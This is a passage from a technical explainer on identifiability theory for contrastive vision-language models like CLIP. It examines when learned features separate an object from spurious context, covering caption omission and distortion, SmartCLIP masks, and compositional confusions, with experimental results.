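The last step, from "depends only on content" to "recovers the content", has a gap. The proof relies on the inference that h₁ and h₂ must be one-to-one because the entropy terms force their outputs to be uniform over a cube. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They wrap a square k times around a disc and then reshape the disc into a square. The resulting map is smooth and its outputs are uniform, but k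 different contents share almost every output. With k = 2, the contents (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) get the same features. Encoders that use this map reach the minimum without recovering the content.

Cai and colleagues made the same inference in an earlier version of their theorem. They now claim only *local* recovery, meaning that h is invertible in a small region around almost every point. The conclusion that the features do not depend on style still holds. It is unclear whether real training ever produces a folded solution like this one.

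### Why style stays predictable

Daunhawer and colleagues checked their result on simulated data, where they knew every latent variable. They passed normal variables through random invertible networks, trained the encoders, and tried to predict each group of variables from the learned features. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none. In these simulations, each style variable changed between the two views with probability 0.75:

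| Simulated data | Content | Style | Specific to one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent variables | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlations within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Content affects style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The 0.87 does not contradict the theorem. Suppose style equals 2c plus noise, where c and the noise each have variance 1. Style then has variance 5, and c accounts for 4 of it, so a feature that equals c predicts style with an R² of 0.8 even though it contains no other information about style. This explanation does not cover the correlations within groups. Those correlations reduce the effective number of content dimensions, which probably leaves the encoder with room for some style.

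Predicting grass from a model's "frisbee" features therefore doesn't show that the grass in the picture affects those features. Showing that requires editing the grass. Flexible probes need particular care because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could do so much on their own.

A second test used rendered scenes with an object, a coloured background and a spotlight. The captions always gave the object's shape and position. They also named its colour, but the word came from a randomly chosen palette, so it did not correspond exactly to the picture. The features captured shape and position well once they had three or four dimensions, and with more dimensions they also captured the object's colour. They mostly discarded the background colour, which no caption mentioned.

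### When captions mention the grass

Take two photographs of a dog catching a frisbee, with these captions:

- "a dog catches a frisbee on the grass"
- "a dog catches a frisbee on the sand".

If captions always name the surface, then the surface is content in Daunhawer and colleagues' sense, just like the frisbee. Contrastive training then encourages the model to keep it, because when both pairs are in the same batch, the surface may be the only thing the model can use to match each caption to its photograph.

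A model could therefore satisfy the theorem perfectly and still use grass as a spurious contextual cue. Suppose its image features are (X + Z, Z), where X is again the frisbee and Z the grass. If the text vector for "frisbee" is (1, 0), the score is X + Z and grass raises it, but if the text vector is (1, −1), the score is X and grass has no effect. The image features contain enough information to separate frisbee from grass in both cases, so whether grass affects the score depends on the text vector. The theorem doesn't determine the right text vector, because it assumes that every caption contains all of the content, while a prompt like "a photo of a frisbee" leaves out the surface.

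### When captions omit or distort something

If the captions say only "a dog catches a frisbee", the grass is part of the image alone. But it can't be part of m₁, because m₁ has to be independent of the content and grass tends to appear with frisbees.

In Cai and colleagues' model, an image depends on image-specific noise and a set of semantic variables, which may be related to one another in any way. A caption can omit some of these variables (*selection bias*) or give wrong values for others (*perturbation bias*). In one of their examples, a picture shows a large black cat and the caption describes a red cat. The caption omits the size and gets the colour wrong, so only the shape is reliable.

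They prove that encoders at the minimum depend only on the variables that captions include and never distort. If a caption omits the surface, its vector is the same whether the dog is on grass or sand. The image's vector has to match it in both cases, so the image encoder must ignore the surface. If captions name the surface but sometimes get it wrong at random, both encoders must ignore it.

So if no caption mentioned the surface, replacing the grass with sand would not change the ideal model's features, however often frisbees and grass appeared together. The features would still partly predict the grass, since an image with a frisbee is more likely to show grass.

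This suggests an easy remedy, deleting a misleading context from the training captions. Cai and colleagues propose something similar for variables whose distribution is likely to change between training and use. The drawback is that the model may no longer recognise the surface when asked about it.

The remedy also relies on the assumption that the image determines everything. Suppose the dog's head hides most of the frisbee, but the person who wrote the caption saw the throw and mentioned the frisbee. Grass then helps predict the word "frisbee", and training rewards the model for using grass, even if no caption mentions it. Makar and colleagues' assumption about object information excluded the same cases. The theorem also assumes that every caption omits the same variables, but only some real captions of dogs on grass mention the grass.

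The experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions roughly hold. In simulations with ten independent semantic variables, the learned features predicted the variables included in the text almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the variables depended on one another, some omitted ones became partly predictable. Including more variables in the text improved predictions on data resembling the training data. But when the distribution of two variables shifted, omitting or distorting suitable variables during training improved classification.

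They found a similar pattern with real photographs of objects whose colour, shape, size, background and camera height varied independently, though the captions came from templates. In rendered scenes where position affected colour, features learned from captions that gave only the shape predicted only the shape. When the captions also gave position, colour became partly predictable too.

### Captions that name different things

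Variation between captions can help separate concepts. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives each caption a mask m, a list of zeros and ones that selects the concepts the caption mentions. If z is the full set of concepts in the image, the caption depends on m ⊙ z, which keeps the selected concepts and sets the rest to zero. The model learns to infer the mask from the caption, selecting as few features as it can, and then compares only those image features with the text.

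They prove that this block-identifies the group of concepts in each caption, and any union or intersection of those groups. In their example, one caption mentions a bear and a pen, and another mentions a bear and a chair. Only the bear appears in both, so training can isolate it even if no caption mentions a bear alone. Likewise, the captions "a frisbee on the grass" and "a dog with a frisbee" would isolate the frisbee. If every caption that mentioned a frisbee also mentioned grass, no intersection could separate the two.

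Xie and colleagues assume that the encoders are invertible, which rules out the folded maps in Cai and colleagues' counterexample. They also require *full support*, which means every possible state of the concepts must sometimes occur with every mask. They acknowledge that real data can violate this when some images have few captions. A more basic problem is that people mostly mention what is in a picture. A mask that selects "frisbee" will rarely occur with a photo of an empty lawn, because few people would write "no frisbee" in the caption.

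They fine-tuned CLIP with this method on about a million images with long captions. The larger of two models ranked a correct caption first for 66.0% of MS-COCO pictures, up from 56.1%. An earlier method for long captions reached 62.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.3% to 72.5%, which the researchers attribute to its short class names. In a separate experiment, training with five captions per image instead of one raised retrieval accuracy on another collection from 53.6% to 56.4% in one direction and from 39.3% to 41.2% in the other. This is consistent with the theory, but more captions also mean more training text. Retrieval scores can't show whether the model isolated the bear, because a model that mixed bears with chairs might still find the right caption.

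### Why CLIP confuses compositions

A model may recognise every concept but not how the concepts relate. For example, CLIP may confuse "a bulb in the grass" with "grass in a bulb". In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a failure of identifiability. In their graph, the shared content affects the image and every token of the caption, and each token also depends on the ones before it. They first claim that contrastive training still recovers the shared content, but Cai and colleagues' counterexample seems to affect this claim too.

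Their main result is that more than one text encoder can achieve the same training loss. One distinguishes all captions correctly. Another, which they call pseudo-optimal, gives the same vector to captions with different meanings. They describe three kinds of confusion:

| Change | Original caption | Caption with the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | "a white cat and a black dog play" | "a white dog and a black cat play" |
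| Replace | "a horse on the grass" | "the grass on a horse" |
| Add | "flowers" | "no flowers" |

The first two start from the harmless assumption that a good encoder should give "a black dog and a white cat play" nearly the same vector as the original caption. The pseudo-optimal encoder also treats mixtures of the two word orders as equivalent. Chen and colleagues concede that their theory does not show which encoder CLIP learns in practice.

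At the exact minimum, both text encoders must match the same image vector for almost every training pair, so they must also match each other on almost every training caption. They can differ only on captions that training practically never contains. If pictures of white dogs with black cats were common, the pseudo-optimal encoder would mismatch their captions and its loss would rise. The theory can therefore explain CLIP's mistakes if the confusing captions are rare. It is easy to believe that captions describing grass on a horse are rare, but harder to believe this of captions describing white dogs.

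The theory also treats tokens as continuous variables and does not cover images. The paper uses earlier observations about the distance between CLIP's image and text vectors to explain why CLIP confuses similar pictures.

Chen and colleagues used the A-distance to measure how well the text features separated captions from their altered versions. A distance of 0 usually means that a classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 2 means that it always can. The distance was 1.06 for swaps, 0.98 for replacements and 1.01 for additions. After training on altered captions as negative examples, it rose to between 1.84 and 1.91. They take this as evidence that pseudo-optimal encoders exist. But a distance of 1.06 corresponds to a classifier that is right about 76% of the time, so the original encoder seems to have distinguished the captions partly, and the training helped a good deal.

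They also altered captions twice to make harder negative examples. For the TripletCLIP method, they report that this raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 64.8% with one training set and from 74.5% to 76.5% with another. Averaging the seven categories they list gives smaller gains of 0.4 and 0.7 points.

These confusions matter for contextual cues because some remedies depend on careful wording. If a text encoder encodes "a lawn with no frisbee" much like "a lawn with a frisbee", researchers can't use the first caption to measure what the lawn contributes. Naming the context in the caption, as *PerceptionCLIP* does, has the same weakness.

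### What would separate the frisbee from the grass?

In Causal-LLaVA, Hu and colleagues aim to spread object classes apart in the embedding. This is not enough to separate a concept from its context, because each class's features can still include its usual surroundings. Separating frisbee from grass requires training data in which one changes without the other, or at least some record of which is which.

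Interventions are the most direct way to distinguish the concept from the context. Suppose the features are (X + Z, X − Z), where X represents the frisbee and Z the grass, and we have pairs of pictures that differ only in the amount of grass. Adding one unit of grass moves the features by (1, −1). A score along the perpendicular direction, (1, 1), equals 2X and so doesn't respond to grass. Real features are unlikely to be this simple, and the edit must not change the frisbee, but a few such pairs can provide information that ordinary photographs would not, however many we had.

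Data from several environments can partly replace interventions. If 90% of frisbees are on grass in one collection and 50% in another, a grass feature will predict frisbees much better in the first, while a frisbee feature should work about equally well in both. The environments have to differ in how often the object appears with the context, so two collections of park photographs would not help much. Cai and colleagues point out that methods relying on this variation often need many diverse environments, and they suggest deliberately editing captions as a substitute.

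With labels for the context, researchers can fit one direction to the frisbee and another to the grass. This works only if the data include enough images of frisbees without grass and of grass without frisbees, which is the positivity requirement again. Captions that vary one factor at a time can also help separate the two, and they are cheaper to produce than new photographs. But rewriting a caption changes only the text that the model must match to the image, and doesn't show how the frisbee would look on sand.

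### Do real images and captions fit the theory?

Hardly any large dataset meets the assumptions exactly, because captions and images rarely share a fixed set of content. Cai and colleagues cite a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions. They also counted how often captions in LAION-400M mention each of 146 concepts. The average colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%, compared with about 0.01% for photo-editing effects. Two CLIP-style models trained on this dataset recognised objects and animals better than rarely mentioned things such as emotions. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because emotions may simply be harder to see. The counts also don't measure how often captions omit something in the picture, since nobody recorded what the pictures contain.

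Many of the relevant variables are not continuous either. A scene has a frisbee or it doesn't, and words are discrete. In Daunhawer and colleagues' rendered scenes, the captions used five types of phrasing unrelated to the images. The text features should have discarded the phrasing, but they still predicted it with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing.

The number of content variables is also unknown. A large CLIP model outputs 768 numbers, and if there are fewer content variables than that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the learned features exclude style. The theorems also concern a simplified objective. Cai and colleagues show that the usual contrastive loss approaches a different formula even with batches of unlimited size, so the simplified objective and the usual loss may have different minima.

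Approximate separation may still be enough for many purposes. A user who wants to know whether an image contains a frisbee, for example, doesn't need a feature that corresponds exactly to the frisbee. The photographs with independently varying factors violated the assumption of continuous variables, but the features largely kept what the captions described and discarded the rest.

Suppose a model reports a frisbee when X + 0.1Z exceeds 0.5, where X is the strength of the visual evidence for a frisbee and Z is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. If X is 1 when a frisbee is in plain view and 0 when there is none, the model is right in all four combinations of X and Z. Grass changes the answer only when X is close to the threshold. For example, the model would find a half-hidden frisbee with X = 0.45 on grass but miss it on sand.
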